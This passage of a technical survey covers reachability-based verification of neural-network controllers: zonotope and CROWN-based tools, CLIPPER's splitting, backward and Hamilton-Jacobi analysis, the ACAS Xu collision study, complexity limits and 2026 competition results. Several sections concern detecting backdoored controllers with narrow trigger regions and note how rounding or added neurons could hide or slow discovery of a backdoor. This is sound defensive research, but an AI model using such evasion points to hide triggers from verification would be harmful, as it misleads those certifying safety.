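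This matters for networks because their output sets are usually curved or bent. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), the paper behind CORA's method, argues that convex enclosures are therefore often too conservative. Take a ReLU whose input y runs from −1 to 1. A zonotope encloses its graph between the lines 0.5y and 0.5y + 0.5, a band 0.5 thick. Adding a quadratic term allows a band from 0.5y + 0.5y² to 0.5y + 0.5y² + 0.125, which is a quarter as thick.

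The table compares the main tools. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly translate the loop into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets one variable, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on.

| Tool | Plant | Network | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | Intervals or polytopes | CROWN | Limits on each variable; with polytopes, also on combinations of variables | With intervals, all relationships between state variables |
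| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Zonotopes | Curved dependence on the starting state while it propagates the plant | Some of that dependence when it converts between the two |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Curved shapes and shared factors around the whole loop | Terms that it merges to keep the description short |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | CROWN | The linear part of the link between state and command | The network's curvature |
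| OVERTVerify, OvertPoly | Piecewise-linear enclosures | On/off variables | The exact behavior of every ReLU | The plant's curvature between grid points |

immrax turns the computation of a set into the simulation of a single trajectory. It builds a larger system, called an embedding system, whose state describes the limits of the set. One run of this system gives bounds for all trajectories of the original one. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, wrote the tool in JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing, so it can process many sets in parallel on a graphics processor and compute derivatives of its bounds. The price is looseness. When Shen and Chou compared their own tool with immrax's interval method on a quadrotor, immrax's sets often grew until the numbers overflowed, in up to 95% of trials. Its sets remained very loose even when they cut each initial set into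 64 pieces. The newer polytope method, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, follows the set around a central trajectory and may do better.

JuliaReach combines two methods that are precise on their own, one using Taylor models and the other zonotopes. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) explain that each control period requires a conversion from Taylor models to zonotopes and back, and that a straightforward conversion discards dependencies every time, so the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. Their algorithm is designed to lose less in the conversion. CORA avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes throughout, but its sets gain terms with every operation, so it has to merge some of those terms into simpler ones.

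Descriptions of CROWN-Reach differ on how well it preserves the relationships between variables. Its developers say that they combine CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models. Shen and Chou say that tools of this type typically convert the Taylor model to intervals before applying CROWN, which discards linear relationships. Both descriptions can be true if CROWN-Reach uses the intervals only to bound the neurons' inputs and then inserts the Taylor model into the resulting linear expressions. DiffReach keeps the Taylor model in linear form throughout. It requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the network's output is again a linear function plus an interval. This loosens the bounds somewhat for an individual neuron but preserves the relationships between variables.

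The mixed-integer tools encode the network and the plant in a single problem, so they need no conversion. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that the encodings do not scale to large networks and work only for controllers whose activation functions they can express exactly, which in practice means ReLU networks.

### Refinement by splitting

When a computed set is too large for a proof, a tool can divide the states into cells and analyze each cell separately. Within a smaller cell, fewer neurons are unstable and the plant's dynamics are closer to linear, so the union of the results is usually smaller than the original set. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting the initial set into eight cells reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6.

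CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes splitting the center of its method. It works on a plant in discrete time, in which the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ.

Here F describes how the plant moves on its own, B describes how the command acts on it, ε is a bounded disturbance, and δ is the length of a step. CLIPPER makes one copy of this formula for each step up to the horizon and connects the copies into one large graph. Each copy contains the controller, one node for each component of F, and a linear layer that adds up the terms. For a horizon of 50 steps, the graph contains 50 copies of the controller and takes the starting state and the 50 disturbances as inputs.

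The controller's neurons already have linear bounds from CROWN. To get similar bounds for the plant, CLIPPER starts from a grid of points with a lower and an upper value at each, chosen so that the curve lies between the surface connecting the lower values and the surface connecting the upper values. It then picks a slope, shifts a straight line down until it is below all the lower values, and shifts another up until it is above all the upper values. Every choice of slope gives valid bounds, so the tool can optimize the slope, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

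Air drag, for example, grows with the square of speed. To bound v² for speeds from 0 to 2, the tool can use grid points at 0, 1 and 2. The straight lines between the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie above the curve by at most 0.25, so the tool can use upper values of 0, 1 and 4 and lower values 0.25 below them. With a slope of 2, the upper line is 2v and the lower line is 2v − 1.25, a gap of 1.25. If the tool splits the range at v = 1, it can use a slope of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, which reduces the gap to 0.25 on both sides.

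With linear bounds for every node, CLIPPER can substitute backwards through all the time steps, as CROWN does through the layers of a network. This bounds a later state directly in terms of the starting state, which preserves the relationships between variables and between steps. For the clean controller, it gives x₁₀ = 0.5¹⁰·x₀ exactly. The method first needs a rough box for each step, because the linear bounds depend on the range over which they must hold. By default, CLIPPER computes only these boxes, and it substitutes backwards for the steps where the boxes fail to prove the requirement.

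The search keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole initial set. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute its bounds.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the subproblem.
3. If a counterexample turns up, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list means the requirement holds. Splitting a subproblem omits no trajectory, because every trajectory in it belongs to at least one of the two parts.

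In step 4, CLIPPER can split either a state or a neuron. A state split divides the range of one variable, for example into speeds below 1 and speeds above 1. It can be made at the starting state or at any later step, and it tightens the bounds on every part of the plant that depends on that variable. A neuron split separates the cases where a neuron's input is negative from those where it is positive. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. CLIPPER chooses the split that it estimates, from gradients, would tighten the bound most.

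Akinwande and colleagues compared a version that splits only starting states with one that can also split later states. On two benchmark systems, both versions stopped after creating 96 subproblems. The second took somewhat longer but ended with a set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller. CLIPPER's main weakness is that it reports the state at each step as a box, which brings back the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is probably why CORA obtained smaller sets on the unicycle and navigation benchmarks, in which the vehicle turns.

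### Why a proof cannot miss the bump

With the altered controller in the running example, the loop sends 0.8 to 3.4 in one step. Because 0.8 is in the initial set, any valid enclosure of the first step must contain 3.4, whether the bump is 0.02 wide or a billionth as wide. A sound tool therefore can't return "verified" for this controller.

The tool may still return "unknown", as it might for the clean controller if it used separate intervals. Over the whole initial set, CROWN's bounds on the bump run from −108 to 108, which is too wide to locate it. The tool can narrow the search by repeatedly cutting the undecided cell in half. The first cut separates [−1, 0] from [0, 1]. All three neurons are off in the left half, so the bounds there are exact and the tool proves that half safe. After six cuts, the only undecided cell runs from 0.781 to 0.8125. Its midpoint leads to about 2.46, so it is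 a counterexample. Random sampling needed about 640 runs for a 95% chance of success. For a bump a thousand times narrower, splitting would need about ten more cuts, while random sampling would need 640,000 runs.

Neuron splits find the bump even more directly. Splitting each of the three neurons once divides the initial set at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, where they switch on. All the bounds are then exact, and the largest next state, 3.4, occurs at x = 0.8. Three splits are enough however narrow the bump is, so an attacker can't avoid detection by shrinking the trigger region, but can make the search longer by adding neurons and state variables that have to be split.

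This guarantee applies to the equations that the tool analyzes, which can differ from the real loop in ways that affect safety. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax treats the controller as if it responded continuously, without holding each command until the next reading. With a continuous controller in the running example, a state that starts at 0.8 rises only to about 0.809 and stays there, because the fading bump and the term −0.5x cancel out at that point. No starting state leaves [−1, 1], so a tool could correctly prove the continuous loop safe even though the sampled loop jumps to 3.4.

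CLIPPER makes a different simplification by using a discrete-time plant. For the competition's benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the plant's differential equation with forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. This is exact in the running example, because dx/dt = u is constant between readings. For other plants, a proof about the Euler steps doesn't automatically cover the original equation. Xie and Alanwar, whose own proofs also concern a discrete-time plant, describe how to extend such a proof to the original equation. A validated integrator bounds the discretization error, and the tool enlarges each set by that bound. Covering the times between steps requires an additional enclosure.

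### Controllers with memory

In a recurrent network, like the steam condenser's controller, each layer computes

h_t = ReLU(W_h·h_{t−1} + W_x·x_t + v),

where x_t is the layer's current input, h_{t−1} its memory from the previous step, W_h and W_x are matrices of weights, and v is a constant vector. A reachability tool therefore has to track the memory along with the plant's state. One option is to unroll the network into a much larger one without memory, which grows with every time step. Another is to find a smaller network whose behavior covers that of the original, which often leads to inconclusive results.

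Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes instead. A hybrid zonotope has continuous factors between −1 and 1, binary factors that equal −1 or 1, and linear equations that constrain these factors. The binary factors let it represent nonconvex or disconnected sets, so it can represent a ReLU exactly. Each unstable neuron adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three equations.

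The memory and the current input are correlated because both result from the same starting state. Combining every possible memory with every possible input would include pairs that cannot occur, as using separate intervals for state and command does. Zhang and Xu avoid this by keeping the equations that the two sets have in common, so only pairs from the same starting state remain. They build a set of pairs (x₁, x_t) that link each starting state to the state t steps later. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and the same pairs can also be used to search backwards from the unsafe set.

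Exact sets take more computation as the number of unstable neurons grows, so the user can limit how many neurons get a two-valued factor. The method replaces the others with a triangle, the region between the upper line from CROWN and the ReLU. It ranks the neurons by the triangle's area, −l·u/2, and treats those with the largest areas exactly. The ranking doesn't depend on how strongly a neuron affects the output. In the running example, the first neuron of the bump has an area of only 0.19, but the network multiplies its output by 300. A neuron with inputs from −1 to 1 would rank higher, with an area of 0.5, even if it had almost no influence on the output. A poor ranking can make the sets larger than necessary, but they still enclose every trajectory.

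The published demonstration is a small system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables, a controller with eight memory units and a horizon of five steps. Nine neurons were unstable by the fifth step, and a limit of nine gave exact sets. A limit of two gave larger sets that contained the exact ones. The sets are exact only for the trained model of the carts, a recurrent network with four memory units that Zhang and Xu trained on data from the carts' equations. The method assumes that all memory starts at zero and that the loop receives no outside signal, so it would need an extension to cover the condenser's requirement, which depends on a varying steam flow.

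## Searching backwards from the unsafe set

A forward proof covers only the initial set chosen for it. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes which states lead into it. This suits hidden behavior because the analyst needs to specify only the harm, such as a collision or an overflowing tank, without guessing what triggers it. If a trigger region can cause the harm, the result includes the states that lead through that region.

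The backward reachable set contains every state from which the closed loop can enter a target set within a given time. When the target is the unsafe set and the initial set doesn't overlap the backward reachable set, the loop is safe up to that time from every initial state. If the two sets overlap and the computation is exact, every state in the overlap is a counterexample.

### The running example in reverse

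Under the altered controller, the first step back from |x| > 2 gives the states in the initial set that become unsafe in one step. They form an interval centered on 0.8, from about 0.7953 to 0.8047.

The search goes back another step by taking this interval as its new target. Each flank of the bump has one range of states that lead into the interval. The flanks are so steep that these ranges are only about 0.00003 wide, one from 0.79133 to 0.79136 and the other from 0.80867 to 0.80870. A state in either range moves to about 0.8 and jumps past 2 one step later. Random sampling would need nearly 100,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting one of them.

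The states from 1.591 to 1.609 also lead into the interval, because the loop halves them. They lie outside the initial set, but the search has to keep them because the bump sends states near 0.794 and 0.806 to about 1.6, and from there they go to 0.8 and then past 2. Three steps back, the part of the backward reachable set inside the initial set already has nine separate pieces.

### Getting around the inverse of a network

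Running the network backwards from the dangerous commands does not recover the inputs that produce them. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output leaves infinitely many possible inputs. The weight matrices between layers also often have no inverse, because they map different inputs to the same output. Albool and Shoukry (2026) add in *BernBRS* that the true backward reachable set is often nonconvex and in many pieces, as it is in the running example.

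Most methods write down the forward relation between a state and its successor, require the successor to lie in the target, and solve for the state, so they don't need the inverse. Zhang and Xu do this exactly for recurrent networks. From their set of paired starting and later states, they keep only the pairs whose later state lies in the target.

Rober and colleagues use cheaper, approximate bounds. For a linear plant, each step back works as follows:

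1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted command leads into the target.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network over this box, using forward bound propagation.
3. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest value for which some command between the linear bounds leads into the target. Each of these is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.
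4. Use the resulting, smaller box as the target for the next step back.

For nonlinear plants, they use a mixed-integer encoding like OVERTVerify's, which takes longer to solve.

The final box contains the true backward reachable set, so it can support a proof of safety, but it can be far too large. In the running example, the smallest interval that contains both slivers runs from 0.7913 to 0.8087 and is about 280 times as wide as the two slivers combined. To get a tighter box, the linear method includes the constraints for all the steps up to the target in each linear program, and it also splits the box from step 1 into pieces. It uses random samples to help choose the splits. Any valid box must contain the samples that reach the target, so the method splits outside the region around them, where splitting can still shrink the box. If sampling misses a trigger region completely, the search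 becomes less efficient but the result stays valid.

Backward analysis can also prove safety in some cases where forward analysis can't. Rober and colleagues give the example of a robot that passes either above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward analysis that keeps one convex set per step has to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle. The backward sets from the obstacle don't overlap the starting area, which proves the robot safe. But backward analysis can likewise include unrealistic states, because the unsafe set doesn't limit which earlier states are considered. A vehicle could reach an obstacle from very far away if it were moving fast enough, so the analyst has to supply limits on speed and other variables, and the analysis will miss any trigger outside those limits.

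If an over-approximation overlaps the initial set, the verdict remains "unknown". An under-approximation, or inner set, contains only states that are guaranteed to reach the target, so a single state in both the inner set and the initial set proves the loop unsafe. Albool and Shoukry compute both kinds at once for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to bound. They tested their method on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, in 108 runs on small boxes of inputs. The older linear-bound method, given about the same computing time, found no inner set in any run, and in 105 runs its outer set was the whole box. The new method's average inner-set coverage of the true set ranged from 2% to 85%, depending on the network and box size, and was lowest on wide networks. The method's guarantees apply only to networks with Bernstein polynomial activations.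 For a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, the guarantees cover a linearized version of the loop, and Albool and Shoukry checked only by experiment that this version matched the simulator.

### Collisions in an aircraft avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed an early version of the table by a factor of 1,000, into 45 small ReLU networks. These networks became one of the most popular test problems in neural network verification, but most of that work checked single decisions, such as whether the network outputs a turn command when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked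 instead whether the aircraft avoid each other.

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: no turn, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong one at 3 degrees per second. It selects which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. Bak and Tran favor the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly.

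Their method rounds the state to the center of a grid cell before passing it to the network. The network then gives a single advisory for each cell, so the tool can simply run it and never has to analyze its layers. While an advisory is in force, the aircraft's motion follows a linear equation, which the tool can solve exactly in reverse. The search goes through these steps:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into cells by relative position, speeds and heading, and combine each cell with every possible last advisory.
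2. Move a cell's states back one second under that advisory.
3. Find the grid cells that the resulting set touches. Run the networks on each one and keep only the cells for which they would have given that advisory.
4. If a remaining cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, a valid encounter leads to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the remaining states.
5. If no states remain, nothing leads to the original cell, and it is cleared.

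A collision found this way applies to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran take a starting state from the result and simulate it with the original networks. If the aircraft stay apart, they halve the grid spacing and search again.

The first attempt covered the whole operating range with 1,267,200 cells, 500 feet wide in position. It usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. Another is more worrying because there would have been no collision without the system. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already clear of its path, but the system turned the aircraft back into it. About a minute into the encounter, the two were 254 feet apart.

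Most of these cases involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The search then checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. It found another collision when the aircraft's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Bak and Tran also found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, which took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the collision, the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The two angles are the same direction but very different network inputs, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

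Earlier researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, including sensor noise and realistic maneuvers. They estimated a collision risk of about 1 in 10,000, but such a figure doesn't separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the networks. Comparing the number of collisions with and without the system can also hide the ones that the system creates. To test simulation under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at the same altitude and 150 million with changing altitude. At the same altitude, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a collision, so simulation did show that the system was unsafe. With changing altitude, the rate was only about 1 in 21 million. The simulations also missed the more extreme speeds, shown here in feet per second:

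| Collisions found | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude, fastest own aircraft | 452 | 882 |
| Same altitude, slowest intruder | 928 | 390 |
| Changing altitude, fastest own aircraft | 343 | 964 |

Earlier formal verification had not found these collisions because it covered only small sets of starting states or simpler systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved a related system safe with both speeds fixed in 227 processor-hours. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of their larger networks safe in 61 seconds, or roughly two processor-hours if all 128 virtual processors were busy. However, the earlier method could also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

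Rounding can hide a backdoor from the search. In the running example, suppose the grid cells are 0.02 wide and have their centers at 0.79, 0.81 and so on. The bump is zero at every center, so the rounded loop is safe and the search proves it. The original controller still fails at 0.8. Bak and Tran point out that a proof for the rounded system doesn't cover the original one. For the proof to apply, an operator has to install the rounding step in front of the real controller. In this example, that would also disable the bump, because the network would never receive an input that activates it.

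Rober and colleagues object that rounding changes the controller's behavior and that the method doesn't handle continuous commands. When the controller chooses among five advisories, the search can try each one that might have led to the present state, but it can't try every possible throttle setting or steering angle. The number of cells also limits the method to networks with few inputs.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

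Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is an older method that computes the backward reachable set from a function defined over the whole state space. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is zero or negative exactly in the unsafe set. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest margin the plant reaches between time t and the horizon T if it starts from x at time t under the worst-case disturbance. The states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set. Without disturbances, V(x, 0) is the robustness value of the requirement "always l(x) > 0", computed for every starting state at once.

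The computation starts at the horizon, where V equals l, and works back in time. In the running example, l(x) = 2 − |x|. If x' is the next state, V with k steps left is

V_k(x) = min( l(x), V_{k−1}(x') ).

Take the state 0.79135, which lies in one of the slivers. With one step left, V is about 1.2, because the state only moves to about 0.8. With two steps left, V is about −1.2. In continuous time, the same rule becomes a differential equation:

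min( ∂V/∂t + H, l − V ) = 0.

H is the lowest rate of change in V that the disturbances can produce as the state moves. The second term ensures that V never exceeds the current margin.

Standard software stores V on a grid of states. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points, five need 10 billion and six need a trillion. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. A neural network trained to approximate V would need no grid, and *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) suggests learning-based tools for larger systems. But the approximation can be wrong in a small region that the training samples missed, so it provides no guarantee without a separate bound on its error.

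In November 2025, Lin and colleagues extended the method to controllers that act on inaccurate estimates of the state, such as a camera-based estimate that is off by half a meter. They treat the error as a disturbance with known limits. For a neural controller, they use a network verifier to bound the commands the controller could give for every estimate within those limits. They then assume the worst command in that range, which may overstate the danger but doesn't understate it.

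In one case study, a rover navigates between obstacles at night, and its position error grows until it turns on its headlights. Bounding the network's commands at 100 million grid points took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. For the conventional controller that the network imitates, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from every grid state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found.

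On a simpler version of the rover problem with three state variables, NNV, a tool that propagates sets, produced backward sets 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. NNV's sets are larger because it encloses its set in a box after each step, which causes the wrapping effect, whereas the grid method does not fit a shape around the set.

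In both experiments, the tool could still miss a narrow trigger region between grid points if the controller always knew the exact state, because the tool would evaluate the network only at those points. In the comparison with NNV, the assumed estimation error prevented this. It was larger than the grid spacing, so the ranges of estimates around neighboring points overlapped and the verifier covered every input between them. A more serious limitation is that the method, like immrax, models a controller that responds continuously, so an analyst would have to add the control period to the model.

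### Backward sets for a backdoored car

Li and colleagues applied Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the crash version of the backdoor in *Stop-and-Go*. They assume the trigger region is known and use it as the target, so the method can't discover an unknown backdoor. A defender can use it to find which ordinary traffic situations can turn into the trigger condition, and how long before the trigger they occur. The driver of the vehicle ahead may accelerate or brake freely within limits, so the backward reachable set contains every situation from which that driver could cause the trigger condition.

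The equation needs a formula for the plant and controller together, and a trained controller doesn't have a simple one. Li and colleagues therefore fit a surrogate to data from a traffic simulator. They replace the three state variables with the ten products of degree three that can be formed from them, such as a speed cubed or a speed squared times the gap, and find the linear equation that best predicts how these products change. This Koopman approximation follows the same principle as FReaK's linear surrogate. A linear system is easy to divide into smaller parts, which reduces the amount of computation.

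Li and colleagues computed backward sets for up to 10 seconds before the trigger condition, drew 1,000 random states from them and simulated the actual controller from each one. More than 99% reached the trigger region. In the 10-second example, the vehicle ahead only has to slow down very gently to cause this, so a defender can't rely on a monitor that watches for sudden braking. They propose training the controller to stay in states from which the trigger region is unreachable, whatever the vehicle ahead does.

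This defense depends on the states outside the computed sets, and the experiment didn't test any of those. The 99% figure shows that the sets contain few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous states they leave out. Li and colleagues do derive a limit on the surrogate's accumulated error. If the error in each step is at most ε, they bound the total by

ε·N / (1 − γ),

where N is the number of lifted variables and γ < 1 is an upper limit on the eigenvalues of the surrogate's matrix, which determine how quickly old errors fade. They assume the limit ε and don't establish it for the traffic system. The derivation also replaces the size of the matrix's powers with a sum of powers of its eigenvalues, which can be too small for some matrices. Even if the formula holds, the bound can be very loose. In their own numerical example, N is 3 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.997, so the total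 could be 1,000 times the error of one step. A guarantee would require enlarging the backward sets by a proven error bound, and with a factor like that they might cover most of the road.

### Joining forward and backward analysis

Over-approximations tend to grow with every step in either direction. A tool can limit this by working forward from the initial set for part of the horizon and backward from the unsafe set for the rest. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method that does this for nonlinear plants in discrete time. The method divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. The loop is safe if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe set and the last one doesn't touch any of the backward sets. Any trajectory that becomes unsafe in the final B steps must be in a backward set at step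 F, so the two checks cover the whole horizon.

The backward part solves the same kind of problem as the method of Rober and colleagues for nonlinear plants, but it needs no limits on the commands. It starts with the plant's entire operating range and computes a box around the states that could lead into the target. It then computes tighter bounds on the plant over this box and uses them to shrink the box further. The cycle stops after ten rounds or when the box's volume hardly changes.

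For an aircraft attitude controller with six state variables, the method of Rober and colleagues returned a box covering 63% of the operating range by volume after five steps back. This refinement reduced that to 0.02%, and for the medium-sized network it took 1,060 seconds instead of 1,903. Part of the gap in volume arose because the older method often hit its time limit before its bounds were tight.

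The next table compares how many seconds FABRIC and forward analysis alone take on medium-sized networks. Forward analysis proves in one run that the plant avoids the unsafe set and reaches its goal, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each property.

| System | State variables | Steps (of which backward) | Forward only | FABRIC, avoids unsafe set | FABRIC, reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
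| Cart | 4 | 20 (5) | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Car | 4 | 50 (3) | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 (2) | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

The avoidance result matters most for hidden unsafe behavior. FABRIC was slower than forward analysis on the cart, where forward analysis took only two seconds, but it was 4.5 times as fast on the car and 1.7 times as fast on the aircraft. Proving that the plant reaches its goal requires inner sets, which take longer to compute because the tool has to check each candidate with a forward computation.

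Akinwande and colleagues used backward analysis for at most a quarter of the horizon because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. Most of each proof therefore depends on the initial set, which was small in these tests. The car's starting position varied by only 0.05 in each direction, on a field 24 units wide. Searching the whole field for a trigger region would require repeating the forward analysis for many such sets, although the backward sets could stay the same.

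## How reachability scales with state dimension, time horizon and network size

An analyst needs either very large initial sets or very many small ones to cover a controller's whole operating range. Complexity theory shows that no method can be fast on every controller, but it doesn't predict how long a particular controller will take to verify. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results, CORA verified a drone with 12 state variables in half a minute, while no tool could verify a spacecraft with four.

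### What complexity theory rules out

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, even for a ReLU network alone, deciding whether any input from a given set produces an output in a given target set is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed input, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on some networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and traced the difficulty to the number of ReLUs. Fixing which ReLUs are on or off makes the network linear and the problem easy, but if k ReLUs can be either on or off over the input set, there are up to 2^k combinations.

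Many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of w ReLUs each has at most about w^(k·d) linear pieces, and an algorithm can check them one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this simple method is essentially optimal in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems. Because the exponent grows with both the number of inputs and the number of layers, shallow networks with few inputs are the easiest to check.

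A closed loop over T control steps contains T copies of the network in sequence, so its effective depth grows with the time horizon. The competition's single pendulum has two state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. One copy of this controller has at most about 25^4, or 390,000, linear pieces. Over 20 control steps, the upper bound is about 10^112, even before accounting for the plant's curvature. Yet CROWN-Reach verified the pendulum in 0.65 seconds. It doesn't need the exact reachable set, and trajectories from a small initial set use only a few of the possible pieces. Akinwande and colleagues report that only 7 of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable on CLIPPER's first pass.

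An attacker might still design a controller to be hard to verify. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) showed that this difficulty doesn't always depend on exact coincidences between weights, so a little random noise doesn't always remove it. The proof turns a logic formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together, so verifying a limit on the output would solve a hard logic problem. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight changes the verdict with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian points out that the theorem concerns worst-case networks and doesn't show that typical trained ones are hard to verify.

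Reachability is undecidable without a time limit. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this with a controller that executes a computer program. The state consists of three numbers: the program's current line and its two counters. At each step the network computes the next three numbers, which become the plant's new state. The loop reaches the target exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The proof needs only one starting state and six hidden layers. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) similarly proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether all trajectories settle at the target.

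These proofs don't apply when the horizon is fixed. If the plant is piecewise linear, T steps of the loop are equivalent to one large ReLU network, and an algorithm can always decide whether the loop is safe for those T steps, given enough time. Running it for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find any violation, but will never end if the loop is safe. For nonlinear plants, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that even the fixed-horizon question is undecidable. Tools that use over-approximations can still prove many individual loops safe if they are allowed to answer "unknown" for others.

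### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 benchmark systems, using the same 64-core server. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, making them much smaller than some networks that tools can analyze in isolation. The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for selected cases. It leaves out immrax, which analyzes a controller that responds continuously and has only six reported results.

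| System | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s (30) | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | not verified |
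| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s (30) | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | unknown, 95 | no result | smaller set only, 7.5 |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s (500) | smaller set only, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | no result |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 |
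| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | smaller set only, 9.5 |

CROWN-Reach's result for CartPole appears under the name "Balancing". The verdicts hardly changed from the previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. The main improvement was that JuliaReach got faster. For example, its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

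### State dimension and splitting

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. All three tools verified cruise control, which has six variables, in about three seconds or less, but CORA took nearly seven minutes to verify the standard navigation controller, which has four. The airplane has 12 variables, but its short times don't measure how hard a proof would be, because the airplane violates its requirement. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods.

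Dimension matters most when a tool has to split the initial set. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut three of the six uncertain variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two. The resulting 1,024 cells took an average of 3.4 seconds each. Cutting all six variables into eight parts would have produced 262,144 cells and taken the same server ten days.

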